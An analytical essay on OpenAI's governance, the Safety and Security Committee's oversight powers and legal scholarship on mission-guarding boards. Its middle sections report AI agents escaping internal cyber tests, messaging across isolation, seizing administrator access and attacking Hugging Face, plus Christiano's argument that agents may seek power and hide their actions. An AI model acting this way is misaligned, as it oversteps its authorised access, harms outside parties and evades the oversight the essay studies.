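
Some of the ties are also more worrying than others. OpenAI's customers have different interests from its investors, since they would rather pay less. Nubank and BNY are large banks that could probably switch to another AI company fairly easily. Sierra seems more dependent on OpenAI because it builds its own product with OpenAI's models, so a long delay to a new model could hold back its business. Ogunlesi's firm has a stake in the growth of AI as a whole. If OpenAI's directors ever concluded that the mission required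 the industry to slow down, a fund that finances data centres could lose money no matter which company slowed down.

Directors with business ties stand to lose from some decisions that the mission might require, although such ties do not determine how they vote. D'Angelo already ran Quora when he voted to dismiss Altman. The public cannot see how directors handle these conflicts. OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. It agreed to set up audit, compensation and nominating committees of only independent directors, but by September 2026 it had not publicly confirmed that they existed or named their members.

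## 2024 to 2026: the Safety and Security Committee at work

The Safety and Security Committee, made up of a few of the nonprofit's directors, can make OpenAI hold back a model that its managers want to release. This is the nonprofit's most direct power over the operating company. OpenAI created the committee on 28 May 2024, soon after it began training its next major model. At first the committee could only advise.

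### From giving advice to halting releases

Four directors led the original committee: Taylor (the chair), D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. OpenAI also gave seats to five employees: the chief scientist and the heads of four safety and security teams (OpenAI, 2024). Six of the nine members therefore worked for the company, including Altman, the chief executive, whose decisions the committee would have to examine. Nakasone joined in June. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board.

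When the review ended, OpenAI turned the committee into what it called an independent oversight body. In September 2024, it named Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman had left the committee, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*.

The committee also gained some authority over releases. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and could delay one until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns. This wording left unclear whether the committee could delay a launch if the full board, which again included Altman, disagreed. In a February 2025 document for an AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) described the authority to delay a release as the committee's own.

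The attorneys general settled the matter in October 2025 by making Kolter's oversight a key part of their agreements with OpenAI, Fortune (2025) reported. The committee had to stay with the nonprofit, and its chair could not sit on the operating board. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

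OpenAI's managers write the thresholds, so without those words the managers could answer any objection by showing that a model had passed the company's own tests.

### How a review should work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company handles its models' most dangerous abilities. If a model reaches the "High" level in a field such as cyberattacks, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must have those safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

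Together with the committee's own terms, the framework gives roughly this sequence:

1. Staff test how capable the new model is in dangerous fields.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends safeguards.
3. Senior managers approve or reject the recommendations.
4. Managers brief the committee on the safety tests. The committee can ask for more evidence, require further safeguards or halt the release.

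The committee comes last and sees mostly what managers choose to present. It should also receive reports on how models behave after release and hear regularly from the safety and security teams. Kolter may also attend the operating board's meetings and receives its papers, so he could learn, for example, that managers wanted to bring a launch forward. But if managers have told neither board about a problem, he will not find it in the papers.

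The contract giving the committee its right of approval on safety and security is still unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company must ask before it acts or only has to stop if the committee objects. A right to object would be much weaker, because managers would not have to bring their plans to the committee, and it could object only if it heard of them in time.

It is also unclear how far the right extends. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI whether the committee had reviewed its contract with the Pentagon in early 2026, which a director could see as a safety decision or as an ordinary sale. According to Delaware's summary, the committee oversees how OpenAI develops models, but the strongest measure the summary names is halting a release. It does not state whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test, although a model can do damage before its release.

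The nonprofit board's unpublished resolution on the committee's powers might help answer these questions. OpenAI has also kept private the agreement under which the operating company supplies the nonprofit with staff and other resources.

The Preparedness Framework is public but out of date. OpenAI last revised it in April 2025 and had promised to review it at least once a year. By September 2026 it still did not mention that OpenAI had two boards or that the committee could require safeguards. In 2024 OpenAI had said that the committee would approve a single framework for judging launches. If that framework includes the Preparedness Framework, the committee is partly to blame for letting it go out of date.

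In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's earlier Preparedness Framework. The new framework applies largely to released models, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models in use inside the company. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each violation of the new framework. No comparable fine seems to back the stricter promises in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI's managers are more likely to keep them if the committee insists.

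### Two formal delays

The best public evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman on 12 May 2026. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that many other times it had held up a model by asking for information or more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

This sworn testimony, from the person who knew most about the subject, shows that the committee does not approve everything it sees. The informal delays may matter as much as the formal ones, because managers who expect the committee to send back weak evidence have a reason to run better tests beforehand.

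But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it has asked only for delays that did the company little harm. Few managers would resist waiting a week while engineers fixed a known fault. They would be much more likely to resist waiting six months while a competitor took the market, and Kolter's testimony does not show that the committee has ever asked for such a delay.

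Kolter also said that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety, in teams that dealt with guardrails, dangerous capabilities, human values and other matters, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. The committee relies on the results of these teams, whose members work for the operating company and report to its managers.

Taylor testified that day that the operating company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. His remarks sound worse out of context, because he was answering a lawyer's question about whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. It had none, and nobody expects a board committee to run its own laboratory. But the nonprofit can overrule the company on safety, and if Taylor thinks of it mainly as a source of grants, he may see little need to give its committee staff or to encourage it to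 disagree with managers.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two months after the trial, OpenAI had the most serious safety failure in its history. AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from its internal cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models had been running with reduced safeguards. The main one was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

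Not For Private Gain pieced together what OpenAI's staff knew from the company's disclosures and press reports:

- **May:** Agents that should have been isolated from one another began exchanging messages. A team at OpenAI noticed but did not understand the significance.
- **27 June:** OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".
- **4 July:** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the cybersecurity tests three days later.
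- **The following weekend:** About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI had not yet realised that its own models were responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that they were.

Agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

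The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May, June or early July. The committee made a bad mistake if it knew by 4 July and let the tests resume. If it did not know, the company failed to give its overseers information they needed, much as it had when the old board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The second explanation seems more likely, because some staff who saw the warnings did not think them serious enough to stop the tests.

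That would be partly a fault in how the oversight was designed. The committee's regular briefings cover major releases, and OpenAI was not preparing to release the research model. A dangerous model that stays inside the company might therefore never come up for review. A fixed rule could help, such as requiring staff to tell Kolter within a day whenever a model gets past the limits of a test. Nobody would have to decide first whether the event was important.

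The committee was responsible for overseeing how OpenAI develops models, so it could also have asked better questions beforehand. OpenAI has software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but the company admitted that it was not running this software on the tests in question. It had reserved its monitoring mainly for the work it considered most dangerous. A committee member might have found the gap by asking for a list of everything the software did not cover.

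After the attack, OpenAI (2026) said that it was conducting a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". Fortune (2026) reported that a spokesperson repeated this three days later, after Brockman had avoided journalists' questions about the incident. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the models' behaviour. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August.

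"Oversight" could mean that the committee questioned employees and told the investigators what to look for, or only that it read a draft. The committee also had an interest in the outcome, because a thorough review would have to cover what the committee's own members had known. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by the second week of September, according to a TechCrunch report that Сизов (2026) relayed in Ukrainian in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*.

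Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that the company had "redacted many important details", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar told OpenAI that its answers were insufficient and that it had failed to release the logs he had asked for. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that California's attorney general is also investigating, and that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents in October. California seems best placed to find out what the committee knew, because its agreement with OpenAI directly covers the committee's duties.

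### Astra and the training pauses

On 7 August, while it was investigating the attack, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a more powerful model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI also said that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But according to Axios, OpenAI later reported that a related model in a separate test had used material left behind by other agents to give itself administrator access.

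On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. This stage of training rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new rules for stopping dangerous activity. Monitoring software alerts the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

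OpenAI did not mention the committee in that announcement. It presented the pause and the new rules as the company's own decisions and told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said the pause involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it expected the monitoring to add about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered.

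The pause counts in management's favour, because a company that cared only about profit would probably have looked for something cheaper. It is weaker evidence about the nonprofit. Managers who choose to pause training can also choose to restart it, and OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, two days after it published the report on Hugging Face. The committee may have examined that decision, but nothing in OpenAI's public account of the pause indicates that the committee had to.

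On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later, with stronger protections against harmful use (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

TechCrunch reported that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. If so, its members must have decided not to halt this one. They could have had good reasons. OpenAI argued in August that models of this kind should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, an argument based on the mission rather than profit. OpenAI also restricted the strongest cyber features, although Axios noted in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that this would also prevent some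 legitimate security work. The committee may have insisted on the restrictions, or managers may have proposed them first.

The timing of Astra's release is harder to defend. OpenAI had planned to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, because the existing version set out no safeguards for such a model. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical without making the update, and criticized it for improvising safeguards "at the moment of need". On 18 August OpenAI promised to revise the framework, and it released Astra 16 days later. The committee could have delayed the release until the new standards were ready. It may have found the actual safeguards good enough, but outsiders would then need to see its reasons.

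OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI said in an essay published on 30 November that the company had done this to work on safety and security, and that it had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Late in September OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. The committee has the power to stop a release, so it would be useful to know whether it demanded this or whether managers acted before it did.

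| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it, as far as is known | The committee's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Let the cybersecurity tests continue | Incident responders | Unknown |
| 7 July | Resume the tests after the server crash | The company | Unknown |
| July and August | Investigate the Hugging Face attack | The company, with outside advisers | Oversight |
| August | Pause some training for two weeks | The company | Not mentioned in the announcement |
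| 28 August | Restart the largest training run | The company | Unknown |
| 3 September | Release GPT-6 Astra | The company | Could have halted it |
| September | Pause training and evaluation again | The company | Unknown |
| September | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | The company | Unknown |

The committee may have had more influence than the table suggests. Managers who expect it to demand a pause might announce one first and take the credit. But an outsider would see the same thing if the committee had done nothing. Its power matters most when managers want to go ahead and the committee does not. Apart from the two delays Kolter mentioned, there is no clear public example of such a disagreement.

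### Why Christiano joined

Christiano joined the committee on 9 September, six days after Astra's release. He said in his statement that he now saw a meaningful risk that people would lose control of AI very soon, with catastrophic and irreversible results. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and added that he based these estimates on his own beliefs, not a precise model.

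Christiano's argument begins with AI systems that do AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to automate such research fully within 18 months. Christiano thought it could take several months to several years. Once the research was automated, better AI would produce more and better AI researchers, which would improve AI further. He thought that within six months this could bring more progress in algorithms than the field had made in nearly a decade, and lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

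Christiano also argued that developers, by rewarding AI agents for getting results, might teach them to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. Researchers had long discussed this as a theoretical danger, but he wrote that recent incidents suggested it was more than that. Much faster progress, he argued, would make the problem harder to solve and the consequences of failure worse.

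He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". As a committee member, he has some influence over whether the company improves its safeguards, slows down where necessary and shares its evidence with others. He also thought that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries, which no single company's committee can provide.

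Christiano wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He was encouraged that the committee's other members took the issues seriously. He has a long record in the field, but he wrote this on the day he joined, before he had seen how they would act in a dispute.

Christiano's vote could matter more on the committee than on the full board. If the other members are still the four OpenAI named in 2024, the committee now has five: Kolter and Christiano, who have no vote on the operating board, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, who do. If a simple majority decides, Kolter and Christiano need to persuade only one of those three to halt a release, whereas Kolter had to persuade two before September.

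The three committee members differ in their business ties. D'Angelo, who runs one of OpenAI's large customers, also holds a stake in the chip company Cerebras, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Cerebras signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring agreements. With that stake, he could lose money if OpenAI slowed down and needed fewer chips.

### Part-time members and the company's evidence

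Critics complain mainly that the committee is too small and too busy for its job. All its members are part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants.

Part-time members are not unusual, since most company directors have other jobs, including those who check a company's accounts. But directors who check accounts can rely on an outside accounting firm that examines the records and answers to them. Kolter's committee is not known to have a similar outside firm to rely on. Its members must judge the work of some 200 safety employees, and they usually cannot tell from a summary whether it leaves out a worrying result.

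Having a few employees of its own would make a large difference to the committee. They could read raw test results, attend meetings about incidents and call Kolter when something looked wrong. The operating company must provide the nonprofit with the people it reasonably needs, so money should not be the obstacle. Hiring them directly would be better for the nonprofit, because employees on loan from the company might not want to embarrass managers they would later return to.

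Shortly before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's head of safety systems announced that he was leaving. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the company had also just dissolved its preparedness team, one of the groups that Kolter had described to the jury in May.

In October David Robinson, a safety lead who had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned and called the company's culture "broken". He argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing models and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures", and that current tests cannot guarantee a model will behave safely after release, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. Robinson criticized the company and the industry rather than the committee, but his criticism gives the committee a good reason to seek evidence that does not come through OpenAI's managers.

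OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. Altman had promised in September that such evaluators would have "employee-like access". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

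The messages could matter a great deal. In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the people who knew something was wrong were ordinary employees, and an outsider reading their conversations might have seen the pattern before they did. The assessors would be even more useful if the committee chose what they examined and received their findings directly.

Kolter testified under oath that the committee had delayed models, and nobody has publicly contradicted him, so the *OpenAI Report Card* is too harsh when it says the committee "technically exists on paper". The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because outsiders can verify very little of what the committee does, and Christiano himself wrote that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee does not appear to have made any public statement of its own since October 2026, although several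 official inquiries were under way and its part in September's decisions was still unexplained. It could at least publish how many models it has reviewed, which ones it delayed and for how long, without helping an attacker.

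## Legal scholars on boards that do too little or too much

Kolter's testimony leaves open whether OpenAI's directors would stand firm in a dispute that cost the company a lot of money. Legal scholars have argued about this since the November 2023 crisis. Most expected a board like OpenAI's to give in too easily to investors and employees. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter argued that directors who answer to nobody might also do too much, hurting both the investors and the mission.

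### Why a board might give in

One reason is that AI is expensive. Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar, wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in December 2023 that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". As Fried and Reiter summarise his argument, the pressure comes from OpenAI's need for large cash investments. A board can refuse investors once, but the company will soon need more money from them. Gad Weiss adds that venture capitalists often invest in stages, so they can hold back the next payment if safety work slows growth.

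OpenAI's later fundraising counts partly against Tallarita's argument. In May 2025 the board dropped its plan to end nonprofit control, yet SoftBank stayed, and OpenAI raised another $122 billion the following March. So investors will tolerate a nonprofit that chooses the directors. But the restructuring gave them what they had most wanted, the end of the profit cap, and the board has not publicly imposed a loss of billions on them since. The argument is better at explaining how OpenAI now divides its profits than who controls the company.

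Toner and McCauley, who had lost their board seats in the crisis, argued more broadly in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies must not govern themselves, because self-governance cannot reliably withstand profit incentives. They also pointed to the senior safety staff who had left OpenAI after Altman's return. Taylor and Summers, who had replaced Toner and McCauley on the board, published a response four days later.

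The two former directors knew the company from the inside, but they also had a personal reason to believe that no board could have won. Poor preparation could also explain their defeat. Their conclusion would be weaker if a better-prepared board delayed something valuable and kept its staff. The two delays that Kolter described are limited evidence against their conclusion.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), published in the *Harvard Law Review*, puts more of the blame on employees and suppliers. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a company avoids polluting, and a bidder offers a high price for it because it would make more money by polluting. Each small shareholder knows that their decision will hardly affect the result, so they may sell even if they would prefer the company to stay clean. Directors who want to keep their jobs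 may therefore start polluting before any bidder appears. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". Their suggested defences include transferring power from shareholders to a board like a charitable foundation's.

OpenAI did roughly that in 2019, but it also gave large stakes to people it could not easily replace. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and suppliers with such stakes "superstakeholders". An OpenAI researcher with millions of dollars in shares benefits from the pursuit of profit, and can threaten to leave if the board gets in the way. People who want companies to consider their employees usually think of employees as possible victims of that pursuit. Microsoft was similarly both an investor and the supplier of OpenAI's computing power.

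This explains the crisis better than a theory about shareholders' votes, because OpenAI's investors had no votes. It does not explain why Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, which put his own stake at risk. The crisis cannot be used to measure how much shares mattered to other employees, because it offers no comparison between those who had shares and similar employees who did not.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that amoral drift may be "inevitable", according to Fried and Reiter. That looks too strong, because in the theory drift results from weak legal safeguards as well as markets, and two months after the article appeared, pressure from the attorneys general helped keep the nonprofit in control.

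Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir give a different reason in a 2026 article that Fried and Reiter quote. They write that directors appointed to serve the public usually "lack shareholder backing or financial leverage", which makes their influence "largely symbolic". The recapitalization will test this, because OpenAI's nonprofit now has a stake worth more than $200 billion and can use its shares to choose every operating director. If its board still gives way, a lack of financial leverage was probably not the main problem. But the test isn't clean, because the same stake gives the directors a new reason to protect the share price.

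### Directors who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter agree that a board may do too little, but they argue that scholars have paid too little attention to the danger of a board doing too much. A company that lets a self-appointed board overrule its investors relies on three beliefs: that the company should serve society as well as its owners, that directors chosen by investors won't run it that way, and that self-appointed directors will. Fried and Reiter doubt the third belief.

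Fried and Reiter argue that a company can reward directors for raising profits because it can measure profits. Nobody can measure how much a decision has benefited humanity, so the company cannot reward directors for it, and no one outside the board can dismiss them for getting it wrong. Such directors might be timid, or they might give up too much profit, choose the wrong cause, or pursue the right one so badly that they set it back. Fried and Reiter call it "double trouble" when directors harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. They name the danger "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the company where they think it first happened.

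### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To secure the deal, it agreed to let the ice-cream maker keep its own 11-seat board. Unilever appointed two directors, and the other nine chose their own successors. The board looked after Ben & Jerry's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

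For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disagreements private. The board says its objections persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's board decided to stop sales in the Israeli-occupied territories. The company announced that it would not renew Avi Zinger's licence to make and sell its ice cream in Israel when the licence expired at the end of 2022. Fried and Reiter explain that Israeli law did not allow Zinger to keep selling in Israel while refusing to sell in the territories. Unilever wanted to stay in Israel. At least half a dozen American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and Zinger sued.

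Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022 by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The settlement left the directors, who had tried to end the sales, with no power to stop them.

The directors sued Unilever twice. To settle the first case, Unilever promised to give $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups and to buy from a Palestinian almond collective. At the end of 2025 it moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that removed Ben & Jerry's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Several of them are challenging the changes in court.

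The evidence that the board's plan backfired is strong, though it is less clear how much the plan cost investors. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value in July 2021, but it also published disappointing results that month, and one news report that Fried and Reiter cite linked the fall to rising commodity prices. The New York state pension fund, one of the investors that sold, held $111 million of Unilever stock, less than 0.1% of the company.

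Calling the Ben & Jerry's board too powerful is also odd. The directors could start a fight with Unilever, the owner, but their plan failed because Unilever controlled the business and could sell the Israeli part without their agreement. If they had been able to veto that sale, they might have got what they wanted.

Fried and Reiter are more convincing about the mission itself. The documents that governed Ben & Jerry's under Unilever listed 11 social priorities, such as sustainability and support for cooperatives, and called the mission "nonpartisan". Fried and Reiter think that a stand on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict did not fit that mission. If directors can stretch a mission that specific, OpenAI's directors could stretch "benefits all of humanity" much further. The attorneys general could object, but they would find little in the wording to support their objection.

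### OpenAI as the second case

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The directors put the investors' whole stake at risk by dismissing Altman. He came back, most of the directors lost their seats, and Murati and Sutskever later left to found competing companies. If the directors were trying to make OpenAI safer, their decision may have had the opposite effect.

The crisis put investors at real risk for five days, but less than a year later new investors valued OpenAI at nearly twice as much as before.

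The claim about the mission depends on what the directors were trying to do. Fried and Reiter admit that the directors' motives are uncertain and that "perhaps they just did not like" Altman. They argue that the outcome was bad whatever the motive. That argument holds for the harm to investors, but nobody can tell whether the directors achieved the opposite of their aim without knowing the aim. WilmerHale and the directors both described a loss of trust in Altman. If the directors wanted a chief executive they could trust, they failed, and the later loss of the two executives who had supplied their evidence made things worse. But this does not show that OpenAI became less safe than it would have been if the directors had done nothing.

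The two schools of thought are partly describing the same event, the board's firing of Sam Altman. Scholars who expect boards to do too little point out that employees and investors reversed the decision within a week, while Fried and Reiter point out how close the directors first came to destroying the company. Both can be right, because the board had the power to cause a crisis but lacked the support to get through it.

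### What two failures can show

By Fried and Reiter's count, only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI have had boards that could overrule investors and that investors could not remove. Both went through a very public breakdown, but two cases are weak evidence against such boards. Ben & Jerry's board also lasted about 21 years before its breakdown, and OpenAI's lasted more than four years after the first investors joined.

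There is no good comparison group either. Boards chosen by investors also dismiss popular founders, lose key employees and start disputes that cost billions. Fried and Reiter plausibly doubt that ordinary directors would have caused either breakdown, but they do not show how often ordinary boards cause other breakdowns.

Successes are also harder to see than failures. If the Ben & Jerry's board saved the Waterbury factory, it did so without a public fight, and OpenAI has never named the models that Kolter's committee delayed. A count of public disasters will miss most of the good such boards do, and the times they quietly gave in.

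Fried and Reiter do not claim that such boards always fail, and they say they do not know whether OpenAI's arrangement is good for society. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

Fried and Reiter's forecast for OpenAI is closer to the older view than their title suggests. They doubt the present directors will cause another breakdown soon. Whoever chose these directors presumably expected them to behave differently from the old ones. Rivals have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would protect the public less. Engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere, and the nonprofit's grants now depend on the company's success. Fried and Reiter think the directors may well be tempted to put profit first.

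They expect the opposite danger to grow over the long run, because the directors, the technology and politics will change. When Unilever agreed to Ben & Jerry's board in 2000, it could not have predicted what a later board would do in 2021.

### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Investors might take comfort from companies that have done well under a charity or foundation. The Milton Hershey School Trust holds about 80% of the votes at the Hershey chocolate company, and its trustees choose their own successors. A foundation appoints most of the directors of the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk.

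Fried and Reiter set Hershey and Novo Nordisk aside because the bodies that control them need the companies to make money. Hershey's profits support the trust's school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has four aims. One is to give the company a stable base, which it can do by keeping control. The other three need a steady flow of cash: medical research, hospital work on diabetes, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Neither body has a mission that might require it to stop the company from selling a profitable product.

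That is a good reason to distinguish them from OpenAI, but the difference may be shrinking. Since the recapitalization, OpenAI's nonprofit has owned a large block of ordinary shares and planned to give away billions of dollars. If its directors come to see the nonprofit mainly as a source of grants, as Taylor's testimony suggested, it will behave more like Hershey's trust. That would make the board less of a threat to investors but also give the public less reason to rely on it.

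| Company | Who chooses the directors | Purpose of those in control | Can investors remove those in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's, 2000 to 2025 | Nine directors chose their successors; Unilever chose two | Social mission and brand | No, until Magnum's disputed changes |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit, whose board elects itself | AGI that benefits all of humanity | No |
| Anthropic | Trustees choose four of seven; investors choose three | A balance of public benefit, profit and other people's interests | Yes, by a supermajority |
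| Hershey | A charitable trust with self-appointed trustees | Income for a school | No |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation chooses most of them | A stable company, and money for research and other causes | No |

### Anthropic's removal rule

Anthropic tried to have people guard its mission while giving investors a way out. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. The trust can have up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and choose their successors in consultation with the company. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2026, was one of the first five trustees.

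Anthropic's trustees have less power than OpenAI's nonprofit. They cannot veto a sale of the company and are entitled only to five days' notice of certain major transactions. Some board decisions may require either five of the seven votes or the approval of a particular director chosen by investors. Anthropic has not published the agreement that lists these decisions.

Most importantly, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, and so can presumably remove the trustees. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch". Anthropic has not disclosed the required majority, but its legal advisers say it will rise as the technology becomes more powerful.

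The rule makes trustees less likely to ruin investors over an eccentric idea of the public good. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that it also makes trustees more likely to do too little. But they expect investors to remove trustees only when the trustees seem unreasonable, and to leave them alone when humanity is really in danger, partly for fear of public criticism or government action.

The trustees matter most when the evidence is uncertain, people disagree about whether the danger is real, and waiting is expensive. If everyone could see that a model was about to cause a disaster, an ordinary board would probably stop it too. In the uncertain cases, investors are also most likely to think the trustees are being unreasonable. The trustees would know this in advance and might ask for less caution. A rule that protects investors from mistaken caution will therefore also discourage some of the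 caution that the trust exists to provide.

A stock market listing could increase the pressure. QOSHE's *Harvard Law* (2026), a reposted Fortune article, reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially for an IPO by the start of June 2026. Anthropic's seven co-founders each held slightly under 2% of the company early that year, or about 13% together. Alone, they could block the trustees' removal only if removal required more than about 87% of the votes, and new shares would reduce their percentage. Hart and Zingales's theory also suggests that when a company has thousands of stockholders, each knows that a single vote will hardly matter, and may vote for profit without feeling responsible for what follows.

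Investors also have more ways to act against strict trustees than the public has against lax ones. Anthropic and its large, long-term stockholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that stockholders are unlikely to sue trustees for allowing something unsafe but profitable. OpenAI's arrangement is better in this respect because attorneys general can act for the public.

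### The defence from charity law

Aprill and colleagues, who specialise in nonprofit and tax law, defended the 2023 directors within two months of the crisis. They thought the charity "should have been the star of the show" in press coverage, rather than Altman, who was an employee of an enterprise that existed to advance the charity's legal purposes.

Aprill and colleagues argued that the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit in light of its purposes, so they had to be able to judge whether the chief executive was advancing those purposes. According to press reports, the directors believed that Altman's lack of openness was preventing this. The scholars concluded that, if the reports were right, the directors "were acting responsibly", whether or not they had judged Altman correctly. The scholars added that the employees' letter might have meant more if the signers had not stood to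 make money from the company's valuation.

Fried and Reiter accept that if directors harm investors but advance the mission, one might say the arrangement worked as intended. OpenAI had told its investors that the mission came first and that they could lose their entire investment, which is a good reason not to count harm to investors as a failure in itself.

The article's defence of the directors is weaker on how they acted. Directors must be careful as well as loyal, and these directors could have had a duty to deal with Altman and still have handled it badly. Much of the evidence that they had prepared badly came out after the article appeared in January 2024.

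Charity law also doesn't cover how directors are supposed to win a dispute. Aprill and colleagues recognized this. They thought Altman had become too powerful, both at OpenAI and in Silicon Valley, for the directors to control, and were unsure whether the new board could or would advance the charity's purposes.

### Which remedy for which danger

The scholars propose different remedies because they fear different things. Fried and Reiter favour giving investors a removal right like Anthropic's. OpenAI's investors have only a weak version, since the nonprofit can replace any director they remove. A stronger right would protect them from a reckless board but make the board less independent, so the attorneys general would have little reason to accept it. A court could instead have the power to remove bad directors at an attorney general's request, which would make directors accountable without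 making their seats depend on the share price.

Not For Private Gain has asked for more independent directors and staff, which could reduce both dangers. The board's own staff would make it harder for managers to mislead the directors and could check an accusation before the directors acted on it.

Research on companies owned by foundations gives this idea some support. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep profit from overriding other goals. Other studies found that such companies do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as owners. The two findings are compatible if the directors know the business well but do not run it. At OpenAI, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also vote on the operating board. The research may not fully apply to OpenAI, however, because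 most of the companies studied had missions that fit well with making money.

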